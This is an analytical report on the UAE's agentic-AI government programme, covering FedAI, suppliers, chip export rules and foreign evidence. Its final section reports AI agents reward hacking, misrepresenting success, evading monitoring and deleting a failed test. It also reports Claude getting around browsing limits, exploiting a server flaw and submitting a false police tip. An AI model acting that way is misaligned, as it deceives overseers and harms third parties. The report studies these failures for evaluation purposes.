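People may also want to refuse an AI assistant altogether. Sky News Arabia described Mira as the unified and exclusive platform for UAE government services. If "exclusive" means that Mira replaces the separate federal websites and apps, people will have fewer passwords and fewer places to search, but one fault could interrupt access to passports and health appointments at once. If it also means closing service counters, people who cannot or do not want to use Mira would have no alternative. The government could keep Mira as the only app and still let people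 apply to an employee in person or by phone.

### The emirates' own schemes

The Cabinet's order to connect to Mira applies to federal entities, but each emirate provides many of the services its residents need. Abu Dhabi's TAMM app already brings together more than 1,200 of these services, and Dubai's DubaiNow app about 380, including bill payments and vehicle registration. Al Hamouri expects Mira to make it easier to link federal and local services, but a Dubai resident may need both Mira and DubaiNow for some time.

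Ajman, one of the smaller emirates, was early to report a case completed by agentic AI. In July its digital department said it had carried out the country's first trade licence renewal of this kind, using a system that doesn't need the usual app or web form, according to Al Ittihad. One renewal shows that the parts of the system can work together, but it would take thousands to learn how it handles problems such as a wrong company address or an owner who has died.

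Dubai is at an earlier stage. In October it announced an accelerator to assess hundreds of possible uses of AI across 33 government entities.

Abu Dhabi is working with OpenAI on how to write government rules in a form that AI can read. An inspector can judge whether a restaurant kitchen has "adequate ventilation", but an agent processing the licence needs a standard it can test, such as a minimum airflow. Someone has to set that minimum or instruct the agent to refer the question to the inspector.

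## What technology does the programme run on, and who supplies it?

The government plans to supply federal entities with the technology for AI agents through FedAI, a shared platform that the Cabinet approved on 25 November 2026. FedAI is meant to provide what agents need for jobs as different as checking tax returns and renewing residence permits: an AI model, computers to run it, access to government records and a log of what they have done. Most of FedAI's first 17 partners are Emirati, but the platform will depend heavily on American chips and cloud software.

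### Why the government wants one platform

FedAI's full name is the National Integrated Agentic AI Ecosystem. It includes the technical platform and the companies that supply it. Omar Al Olama's technology and data track launched FedAI.

The government expects FedAI to cut costs, speed up projects and make purchasing more efficient, according to Al Bayan. Much of the saving would come from sharing. Suppose 20 entities each need an agent that reads scanned certificates, and that building one costs 2 million dirhams while adapting an existing one costs 200,000. Building 20 separate agents would cost 40 million dirhams, while building one and adapting it for the other 19 entities would cost 5.8 million. These prices are hypothetical, and the government has not published its own estimate.

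Sharing an agent also spreads its mistakes. If the original agent misreads the dates on certificates from one country, all 20 entities will misread them, although one correction could fix the problem everywhere.

Another aim is to give employees an alternative to unregulated use of online AI tools. An official who pastes a draft contract into a public chatbot sends it to a company that may have no agreement with the ministry. Ministries can ban this, but staff are more likely to stop if they have an approved tool that works just as well.

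### How an entity would obtain and run an agent

Suppose a ministry wants an agent to check foreign degrees. When a nurse from Manila uploads her certificate, the agent has to read it, confirm that the university exists and teaches nursing, compare the course with the UAE's requirements and draft a decision.

The ministry's team would start at FedAI's AI portal, where it could look up approved suppliers, available products, examples of use and the technical requirements for connecting them. If another entity already had an agent that read certificates, the team could adapt it. Otherwise, the team would choose a supplier and a model and build its own.

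The government has published little about the next steps. Normally, a team would connect the agent to the necessary records, test it on old applications with known outcomes and decide which actions need an employee's approval. Al Olama's team is responsible for approving systems, but there seems to be no public list of the tests an agent must pass.

| Layer | Purpose in the degree example | What the government has confirmed for FedAI |
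|---|---|---|
| Computing | Runs the model | Secure government infrastructure, with no public definition |
| Data | Supplies certificates, past decisions and a list of recognised universities | Protection of data, with no details of how agents connect to it |
| Models | Read the certificate and draft the decision | Access to leading global models and "sovereign" hosting of open ones |
| Agents | Carry out the steps and use other software | Entities can develop, adopt, run and share them |
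| Permissions | Let the agent read certificates but not issue a final decision | Governed access, with no details |
| Logs | Record what the agent read and drafted, and who approved it | A planned control tower to track decisions, with no details of its records |

It is safer for the ministry to give the agent an account that cannot open health records than to instruct the agent not to open them. An agent can misunderstand an instruction, and text hidden in a document can mislead it.

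Logs help trace the cause of a mistake. If the ministry wrongly rejected the nurse's degree, the log should show whether the agent misread her certificate, used an outdated list of universities or wrote a correct draft that an employee then changed. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems and human reviewers will continuously audit the control tower. The government's announcement of the 17 partners does not mention these audits, so the claim needs better confirmation.

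Two of the partners, Microsoft and Inception42, already offer something similar to what FedAI is meant to provide. *Inception42, Microsoft partner to scale agentic AI from pilots to UAE operations* (Zaman, 2026) describes how their products work together. An entity builds an agent in Inception42's Catalyst software and connects it to its existing data. Another Emirati product, Core42's Compass, supplies the models and computing. Employees then use the agent inside Microsoft programs such as Outlook and Word, so they don't have to learn a new system. The companies announced this in July, before the Cabinet approved FedAI, and have not said that FedAI will use the same arrangement.

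### The 17 partners

Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, Dubai's Crown Prince and a deputy prime minister, attended the announcement of the partners on 27 November. He said the aim was to move from testing AI to using it in daily government work. The official text, as Al Bayan published it, lists the companies but not what each will supply, so the table groups them by their usual business.

| Usual business | Partners |
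|---|---|
| International cloud computing, with AI models and software | Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Oracle, IBM |
| Emirati cloud computing, data centres and telecommunications | Core42, Etisalat, du, Moro Hub |
| Language models | Cohere, Arabic.AI |
| Agents, data analysis and software for running AI | Inception42, Presight, SAAL, Open Innovation |
| Technology group | G42 |
| Unclear | EDC |

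None of the companies whose line of business is clear is mainly a consultancy, though IBM also sells consulting. The government has not published the value of any contract, and being a partner may only mean that government entities are allowed to buy from the company.

Four of the 17 are G42 and its subsidiaries Core42, Inception42 and Presight. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and another of the President's brothers. The state also has large stakes in Etisalat and du, and Moro Hub belongs to Dubai's electricity and water authority. These links may help the government trust the companies with sensitive data, but may also make it harder for an official to reject a product from a well-connected supplier. Published criteria for approving suppliers would therefore be useful.

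Seven of the nine companies that will help to train federal employees are also FedAI partners.

### Emirati models and the Arabic language

Arabic.AI, which Nour Al Hassan founded in the UAE in 2008, develops its own language models for governments and businesses. According to Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026), the company will contribute AI that suits the government's language, data and infrastructure. The article reproduces the company's press release and gives no test results.

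Good Arabic matters because the country's laws and much of its official correspondence are in Arabic. A model may write fluent Arabic and still confuse two legal terms that differ by one word. Officials could choose between models by giving each the same Arabic regulations and a few hundred questions with known answers, including questions in the dialects people speak at home.

Abu Dhabi's institutions have also built models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, built Falcon. G42 and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence worked on Jais and K2 Think. Ashish Koshy, Inception42's chief executive, told Zaman that organisations across the region use all three.

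The government has not said which of these models FedAI will offer. The 17 partners do not include the Technology Innovation Institute or ai71, a company that builds products with Falcon, though ai71 is helping with training. Entities may still be able to use Falcon, because anyone can download its open versions and run them on their own computers.

### What is "secure government infrastructure"?

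The strategy's 90% target for secure government infrastructure is hard to interpret because the government does not seem to have defined the term. The term could mean a data centre the government owns and runs, space it rents from an Emirati company, or a protected part of an American company's cloud in the UAE.

Officials and companies also call this infrastructure "sovereign", which can mean several kinds of control. Data may stay in the country while a foreign company runs the computers, or an Emirati company may run them with foreign software. Almost any data centre for advanced AI needs foreign chips.

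Core42, an Emirati company, uses Microsoft's Azure cloud for its Sovereign Public Cloud, Zawya reported, so the service runs on American technology. Microsoft also invested $1.5 billion in Core42's parent, G42, in 2024, according to The National (2025).

This may be secure. Microsoft has far more security engineers than most governments, and a ministry that insisted on purely Emirati technology might get a worse system. But calling the service "sovereign" is misleading if someone outside the UAE could interrupt it. For each system, the government could publish where the data is, who runs the computers, who holds the encryption keys and whether the system would work without its foreign supplier.

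### American control of the chips

Advanced AI needs specialised chips, mostly from Nvidia and other American companies. The US government restricts exports of these chips, partly to keep them from China. On 10 July 2026 it relaxed the rules for the UAE, but did not abolish them.

The new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), still requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to most buyers in the UAE. It exempts the UAE's government agencies, two Emirati AI companies, and a list of American companies and their subsidiaries. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) identifies the Emirati companies as G42 and Core42, and names Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle among the American ones. At least six FedAI partners can therefore get these chips without a licence.

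The exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains. A ministry could import an AI server for its own building without a licence. If it wanted a telecommunications company to receive and run the server, the exporter would probably need a licence, because everyone who receives or uses the chips must have approval.

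G42 and Core42 must also "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their approval. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define the phrase. The condition is odd for companies that sell sovereign technology to the UAE government, because becoming American could bring them more fully under American law.

The date falls shortly after Mira is due to open to the public and about a year before the deadline for the 50% target. Mira would keep working if the approval lapsed, because the rule governs the supply of chips, not the use of those already installed. But G42 and Core42 might have to wait for licences just as federal entities needed more computing power.

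A US rule on renting out chips by remote access took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Under the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres need a licence if they use advanced American chips to sell significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for chips going to five countries with a higher risk of diversion, but the UAE is not one of them.

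The US warned that it might downgrade countries that tolerate evasion. One Emirati data centre's dealings with Chinese customers could therefore affect the chip supply of companies that serve the federal government.

American politics could also change the terms. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the July rule, citing reported concerns about diversion to China. She also cited a stake that she said the royal behind G42 had secretly bought in a Trump family cryptocurrency company. Freifeld reports that the UAE is the only country in its new export category that is outside the multilateral export control regimes. The US government introduced the rule without public consultation and could tighten it just as quickly.

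### Who could demand the data?

Data stored in the UAE can still be subject to foreign law. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities with a valid warrant or order can require a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. The company can challenge the demand in court. Such demands usually concern particular criminal investigations, so routine requests for an Emirati ministry's files seem unlikely, but even a small risk may be too much for unpublished laws or Cabinet papers.

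Encryption helps if the government keeps the keys, because the company can then hand over only scrambled data. But an AI model normally needs readable text, so the data must be decrypted wherever the model runs. Some newer chips can process data in a sealed area that the cloud company cannot read. It is not publicly known whether FedAI will use them.

G42 is also testing a system that lets American officials see how companies use US chips in the UAE. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the system tracks every job and every "token" (a small piece of text that a model processes) to detect users whom US or Emirati law bars. G42 could do this by recording who used the chips and how much, without revealing what they wrote. The embassy does not say whether the system will cover ministries' work, or exactly what American officials can see.

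### The cost of changing supplier

FedAI's designers want it to accept new models and suppliers, which should make switching easier. Replacing the model behind an agent may take only a day of programming, but the entity then has to test whether the agent still works. A new model might read certificates better but format a date differently, causing another program to reject the date.

If an entity had 40 agents and one team needed two weeks to test each with a new model, the testing would take 80 weeks, or 20 weeks with four teams. If the entity also had to move its data, rewrite permissions and retrain staff, it might accept a large price increase rather than switch.

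Entities can make it easier to switch suppliers by keeping their test cases, instructions and logs in a form that any supplier's software can read. They should also own this material, since a ministry that leaves its supplier could otherwise lose the record of why its agents behaved as they did. Each entity could practise by moving one working agent to another supplier once a year and publishing how long the move took and how many answers changed.

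### The government's answer to dependence

Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, has openly defended his country's reliance on American technology. "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away," he said, in remarks the embassy quotes. He also said the first advanced chips had arrived and more were coming. The UAE and the United States are building a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the embassy expects the campus's first 200 megawatts in 2026.

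Relying on American chips is a reasonable bet, because no other country could easily supply a replacement, and the UAE might lose access to them if it bought Chinese ones. The UAE also got better terms than most of its neighbours by committing itself. But the bet depends on relations with the United States staying good for longer than one administration.

At home, the government emphasises choice. Al Olama said that technologies change and that governments that invest in readiness and continuous learning keep their lead. With five American cloud companies on FedAI, an entity can leave one that raises its prices or has a long outage. Having five suppliers protects it much less against a US government decision, which could affect them all at once.

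Open models offer better protection because a developer cannot easily withdraw a copy that the government keeps on its own computers. The copy will gradually fall behind newer models, and running it still takes chips, but a somewhat outdated model could keep essential services going for years. The government would have to test its most important agents on such models in advance, and it does not seem to have said whether it will.

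### Could the platform survive an attack?

A shared platform lets the government concentrate its security experts in one place, but it gives attackers a more valuable target. If ministries have separate systems, a stolen administrator password may expose only one of them, but on FedAI it could expose many unless the platform strictly separates each entity's data and permissions. Core42 and the Technology Innovation Institute have agreed to develop local technology for cybersecurity and digital sovereignty, according to Telecompaper's *Core42 and TII partner on sovereign cloud and AI security* (2026). Neither they nor the government has linked that work to FedAI.

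The data centres also face physical danger. The US and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and according to the July export rule, the UAE played "a key role" in advancing American interests during the operation. Data centres are large, fixed buildings that need constant power and cooling, so a country this close to a conflict has to plan for losing one.

Keeping every copy of the data in the UAE makes foreign legal demands for it harder to enforce, but exposes all the copies to the same war. Estonia keeps copies of essential government databases in Luxembourg, in a data centre with legal protections similar to those of an embassy. The UAE could do the same with its records, though it would also need spare chips abroad to run its agents there.

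Backup within the country is also expensive. If two equal data centres each use 70% of their capacity, neither can take over the other's work, because the combined work would need 140% of one centre's capacity. Each would have to leave half of its capacity free, or the government would have to decide in advance which services could stop. It would presumably give passports and medical appointments priority over software that drafts strategies.

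The government has not published such a list, or said how quickly FedAI should recover from a failure. It has good reason to keep the details of its defences secret, but it could safely publish recovery targets and the length of past interruptions. Entities also need employees who can do the most urgent work without an agent. They have such employees now, but after a few years of relying on agents, those employees would need regular practice to keep their skills.

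## What have other governments learned from using AI this way?

The UAE has published few results from its own AI agents, so most of the evidence on how AI changes government work comes from abroad. The United Kingdom has published results from several large trials of an AI office assistant. Civil servants liked it and believed it saved them time, but a department that looked for a productivity gain did not find one. Albania gave an AI system the title of minister, and a year later there was little public evidence that it had reduced corruption in government contracts.

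### Why two British evaluations disagree

From October to December 2024, the UK government gave 20,000 employees in 12 public bodies licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It drafts text, summarises meetings and searches documents the user is allowed to open. Copilot mostly answered one request at a time, so it did much less than an AI agent.

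In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. Only 17% noticed no clear saving, and 82% said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

The 26-minute figure comes from a survey that 7,115 people answered near the end of the trial. Respondents chose a range, and the analysts used its midpoint, except that they counted "more than an hour" as exactly 60 minutes, which may have lowered the average slightly. A bigger problem is that nearly two thirds of licence holders did not reply. Keen users were probably more likely to answer, since only 2% of respondents had never used the tool, while Microsoft's data showed about 20% of licence holders inactive in a typical month. If everyone who did not reply had saved nothing, the average across all licence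 holders would be about 9 minutes.

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial but ran its own evaluation of its 1,000 licences. It asked staff to record in a diary for one week each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long it would have taken without Copilot. About a third returned their diaries. Researchers also interviewed 13 users, held a discussion with 6 colleagues who had no licence, and watched a few people from each group do the same kinds of task.

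The department subtracted time wasted using Copilot. Suppose an official uses Copilot to write three briefings in 40 minutes each instead of 60, then spends 40 minutes on a fourth that is too poor to use. The department would count the fourth as a 40-minute loss, so her average saving per briefing would fall from 20 minutes to 5. It also counted a task as a loss if the official did it only because she had Copilot, such as making a picture for a slide nobody had asked for.

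With this stricter method, most uses still saved a little time, especially written work, but scheduling and making images took longer. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reports no evidence that the time savings improved productivity, and colleagues without licences noticed no improvement either. Slides took about seven minutes less to make but were worse and needed correcting, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*.

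These results are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggested. Both groups used the same tool in the same months, but the cross-government survey asked people how much time they thought they had saved, while the department also asked whether they produced more or better work. An official who finishes her emails 26 minutes early may spend the time on a harder problem, or she may have to wait for a colleague in another team before she can do anything else.

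The department's finding is also weaker than it sounds. The department did not measure output before and after, and six colleagues in a discussion could easily miss a small improvement across a thousand people. The evaluation therefore leaves open whether productivity rose, but it does show that users' estimates alone are not enough to establish a rise.

### Later trials, and agents for the public

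The Department for Work and Pensions used a stronger design, with a comparison group. It gave Copilot to 3,549 staff from October 2024 to March 2025, then surveyed 1,716 users and the comparison group, according to *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). Users' job satisfaction was an estimated 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale, and they rated the quality of their work 0.49 points higher, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*.

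But the department did not give out the licences at random or survey anyone before the trial. Staff who got Copilot may already have been happier in their jobs or more confident about their work. The quality scores were also the users' own opinions, and nobody seems to have asked the people who received their letters what they thought.

All three evaluations tested the AI of late 2024 and early 2025, which was far less capable than today's. In the cross-government trial, policy teams said Copilot struggled with nuance and with sources that had conflicting opinions. The UAE wants its Cabinet AI Advisor to handle both, but a complaint from 2024 is poor evidence about a system launched in September 2026. Measuring productivity has not become easier to the same degree.

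Another British test came closer to policy work. In 2025 the government used an AI tool called Consult to sort more than 2,000 public responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Officials compared its results with their own and found nearly identical themes. This kind of comparison is more informative than a satisfaction survey because it checks the tool against something other than users' opinions. But sorting responses by theme is easier than recommending what to do about them.

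There is much less evidence on agents. Some participants in the cross-government trial experimented with simple Copilot agents and found that the agents had trouble identifying which documents in a folder they had used for an answer. An official who cannot trace an answer to its source has to redo the search to check it, which can use up the time saved.

In January 2026 the UK government chose the American company Anthropic to build an assistant for GOV.UK, its public services website, starting with help for people looking for work. The UAE would learn more about Mira from a trial of that kind than from office surveys, provided the trial measured how many people found work or received the right support.

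### Diella, Albania's AI minister

Albania's Prime Minister, Edi Rama, announced in September 2025 that his new government would include Diella, an AI system meant to take over public procurement and rid it of corruption.

Before Diella was made a minister, it was a chatbot that helped people use the government's services website. Albania's National Agency for Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). Answering questions about a birth certificate is very different from deciding which company should build a road, and the appointment did not in itself give the software any new ability.

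Diella's legal standing is also weaker than the title "minister" suggests. The President's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running the "virtual minister", which left the authority with a person. Diella cannot resign, answer to a court or lose an election. The opposition called the arrangement unconstitutional. In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asked who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions, and whether Albania's use of AI had enough oversight.

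The most serious trouble came from the agency that built Diella, which is under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig public tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), a news agency report on Diella's first anniversary. Sula, a journalist, went further in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026), calling Diella a smokescreen for a plan to divert public money. This is an accusation, and the investigation of the agency is not evidence that Diella itself favoured any bidder.

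Rama was still defending the project at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, where he said Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported. Those aims are broader than corruption-free tenders and harder to test. There seems to be no published list of the tenders Diella has judged, or comparison of their prices and winners with those of earlier tenders.

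Even an AI that compared bids fairly could not have stopped corruption in procurement alone. If officials wrote a specification for an ambulance that only one company could meet, the AI would choose that company. Corruption can also start after the contract is awarded, when an inspector accepts poor work. An AI that reads only the bids would miss both, and whoever runs it can change the instructions, the data or the result. The same is true of the UAE's procurement agent, launched in May.

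### A consultancy report with invented references

In one well-documented case, faulty AI-written advice reached the Australian government. The country's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations, and published the report in mid-2025.

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the Deloitte report credited one of his colleagues with a work she had never written. He then found other references to nonexistent works, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, reducing its reference list from 141 entries to 127. It also disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for some of the work, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

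The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. But either the 14 references that were removed had supported nothing important, or some conclusions now have less support.

Neither the large consultancy nor the government department caught the mistakes, though both had people whose job was to read the report. Rudge, an outsider, found them because the report was public and he happened to know the field. Advice from the Cabinet AI Advisor will probably stay secret, so ministers cannot count on someone like him to read it.

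The UAE's rule that recommendations must come from approved sources would help with this failure. If the system may cite only documents on a closed list, ordinary software can check that every cited document exists. A person, or a second system with access to the text, would still have to check whether each document supports the claim it is cited for. In the recycling fee example, the system could cite a real Swiss report on appliance recycling for a figure the report does not contain.

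### Is the UAE the first?

The UAE presents itself as the first government to adopt agentic AI on this scale. There is good support for that claim as a description of its plans, because no other government seems to have set a deadline for using agentic AI in half its services and operations, but much weaker support for it as a description of agents that already work.

Ukraine opened Diia.AI, an agent on its government services portal, to the public in September 2025. Users could get an income certificate by asking for it in a chat instead of filling in the usual form. The test version offered only this one service, but it opened about 18 months before Mira is due.

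Saudi Arabia is the UAE's closest rival. Its communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, announced a personal AI agent for government services on 25 November 2026, two days after Awienat (2026) reported the UAE's news in *UAE unveils Mira AI assistant to handle government services*. The Crown Prince has ordered an agent for every citizen, resident and visitor, according to Al-Madina's *وزير الاتصالات* (2026). People will speak to it in their own dialect, and it is meant to complete government procedures for them.

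The Saudi agent is due in Tawakkalna, the government's main app, in February 2027, a month before Mira. Al-Madina describes this as the start of a trial and says the agent will become available to citizens during 2027, but Al Watan's *وزير الاتصالات* (2026) reports that it will launch for every citizen in the first quarter. Either country could therefore be first to open its assistant to the whole public, perhaps by a few weeks.

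Saudi officials made a similar promise in November 2025, when they said that Tawakkalna would "soon" offer Shamel, a service for asking about traffic fines, travel and official documents by voice in colloquial Arabic, as Saudi Gazette's *Al-Wagait* (2025) reported. The new agent may extend or replace Shamel.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Albania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Half of federal sectors, services and operations, plus advice to the Cabinet | A personal agent for every citizen, resident and visitor | Public procurement, plus help with online services |
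| Deadline | Mira from March 2027, the 50% target by April 2028 | In Tawakkalna from February 2027, available to citizens during 2027 | No firm date for taking over all tenders |
| Published evaluation | None known | None known, but a first trial has 500 users | None known |
| Legal basis | Cabinet decisions | The Crown Prince's order, with a wider AI policy in draft | A decree making the Prime Minister responsible |

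Saudi Arabia's general ambition is at least as broad as the UAE's. Alswaha spoke of a complete move to government based on AI, and the Saudi Data and AI Authority, which is building the agent, wants Tawakkalna to make visits to government offices unnecessary, according to Akhbaar24's *سدايا*. The complete move has no date or definition, unlike the UAE's 50% target, which has a date and has been defined in several ways.

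Reports also differ on how many Saudi government services were already automated. Al-Madina reported that 85% of government services were fully automated, but Al Watan's report of the same event applied that figure only to services in the finance system. If Al-Madina is right, an agent may add little more than an easier way to request services that are already automated.

The law in both countries still lags behind the plans. Sada's *سدايا تدعو العموم والجهات إلى إبداء مرئياتهم حيال سياسة الذكاء الاصطناعي أولًا* (2026) reported that the Saudi authority asked the public in June to comment on a draft "AI First" policy. This gave people outside the government a chance to object before the policy became final. The UAE does not seem to have held a public consultation on the Agentic AI Project.

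Saudi Arabia has also disclosed that 500 people are testing its agent and that more will follow. This is a small number for a country of about 35 million, and a trial with 500 users could easily miss a serious fault that affects 1 person in 1,000. But the UAE has not disclosed any public test of Mira.

### What should carry over to the UAE?

The British lesson about measurement should apply almost fully to the UAE, because it does not depend on British law or on a particular AI model. If the UAE asks employees how much time agents save them, they will probably overstate it, more so than in Britain, because the UAE ties AI training to promotions. It would learn more by counting correct decisions and the days applicants wait.

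The British savings would also be far too small for the UAE's targets. Twenty-six minutes is about 5% of an eight-hour day, so saving that much time across 80,000 federal employees would add the capacity of roughly 4,300 people. Al Gergawi wants to add the capacity of 720,000. Agents may save much more time than Copilot did, since they can finish a task instead of just helping with part of it, but no published government trial has shown savings close to what his target would require.

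The UAE will probably have problems with checking too. Staff in the business department did not consistently check what Copilot produced, although they knew it sometimes invented facts. Emirati officials under pressure to meet a deadline have no obvious reason to be more careful.

Some British staff avoided Copilot because of its environmental impact, and some used it less when their managers were hesitant. Staff in the UAE may not be as reluctant, because their managers' own assessments depend on adopting AI. Use should therefore be higher, though some of it may be for show.

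The UAE's national digital identity and its rules for sharing data between government bodies should let an agent finish a procedure that in other countries would stop at a department's boundary. Saudi Arabia has the same advantage, and Arab News' *How AI could reshape Saudi public services* (2026) notes that it ranked sixth in the UN's 2024 index of digital government. But each agent may bring a smaller gain in countries with good digital services, because a passport renewal that already takes five minutes online leaves little time to save. The larger gains are probably in the office work behind the website.

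The UAE's size and central direction could also help it produce better evidence than Britain has. Even 20,000 licences covered only a small part of the UK civil service, which has more than 500,000 people. The UAE has to introduce agents to 80,000 employees in stages anyway. If it drew lots to decide which offices went first, it could compare their error rates and waiting times with those of offices still without agents. The two groups would differ only by chance before the agents arrived, which would fix the main weakness of the work and pensions evaluation at almost no cost.

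However, central direction makes unwelcome results harder to publish. Britain's business department reported under its own name that it had found no evidence of better productivity, even though the government was enthusiastically promoting AI at the time. A federal entity in the UAE would have to publish such a finding while its minister's assessment depended on the project's progress.

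## How reliable are AI advice and AI agents, and can officials check them?

The strongest AI models of late 2026 are good at much of what the UAE wants from its AI advisers and agents. They can read a draft law alongside hundreds of pages of older legislation, forecast events about as well as professional forecasters, and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But they make mistakes and sometimes cheat, often enough to matter to a government that handles hundreds of millions of transactions a year.

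Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched records of its own tests for cases in which Claude had gained access to outside computer systems without authorisation. A first scan reduced about 481 million records to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). One person spending a minute on each of the 9.2 million and working 1,800 hours a year would have needed about 85 years.

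Forecasting is closer to the Cabinet AI Advisor's work, though forecasters usually show their skill on questions that have a clear answer within months, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June. A recycling fee's effects may take years to appear, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Skill at forecasting is therefore a better reason to trust the system's estimate of next year's revenue than its estimate of the fee's environmental benefit.

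### How often do agents cheat?

An agent can pass the check on its work without doing the work properly, which researchers call reward hacking. If a ministry told an agent to clear a backlog of 500 applications and counted only how many remained open, the agent could reach zero by closing every application with a missing document.

The security company Gray Swan measures this kind of cheating in 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (shown below) and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported the figures for the other models.

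| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

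Google makes both the model that cheated in 8.0% of runs and the one that cheated in 62.8%, so a federal entity that buys from Google Cloud cannot rely on the supplier's reputation and needs to know which model runs its agent.

The figures are rough. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be higher than that of a model ranked below it. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. The scenarios also give agents a chance to cheat, which many office tasks may not.

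Serious problems appear to be less common in real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used agents to write software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

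Cheating also makes agents look more capable than they are. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. They passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. An entity that accepted an agent on its pass rate alone could be buying a much weaker agent than it thought.

### What went wrong on government websites?

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that during tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four groups. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits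 of its own browsing tool.

Anthropic judged the impact minimal. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police site, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, almost 12 weeks later.

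Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. If an agent renewing a residence permit could not open the applicant's medical result, the government would want it to report the problem rather than search another database for the result.

Chatbots that only answer questions can also do harm. Before the US elections in November, researchers put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the broadcaster NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers on how to vote in October were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into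 missing a deadline.

Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers used a developers' connection for part of the test. The researchers said they had compared that connection with the ordinary website and found similar results.

Mira will have to answer similar questions about deadlines, documents and required steps. At the same rate, a million questions would produce 59,000 potentially harmful answers. Mira should do better, because the government can connect it to official procedures, while a general chatbot may rely on an old web page. But somebody has to keep those procedures up to date. The UAE could run the same test on Mira before March.

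Claude's newest models did well when tested on cheating, but Claude did badly when tested on voting, so a model's result on one kind of test is a poor guide to its result on another.

### How do small errors add up?

Suppose an AI agent needs 50 steps to renew a residence permit and gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent, it has about a 61% chance of getting all 50 steps right (0.99^50). At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance rises to about 95%. Out of 100,000 applications, about 39,500 would contain an error at the lower accuracy and about 4,900 at the higher.

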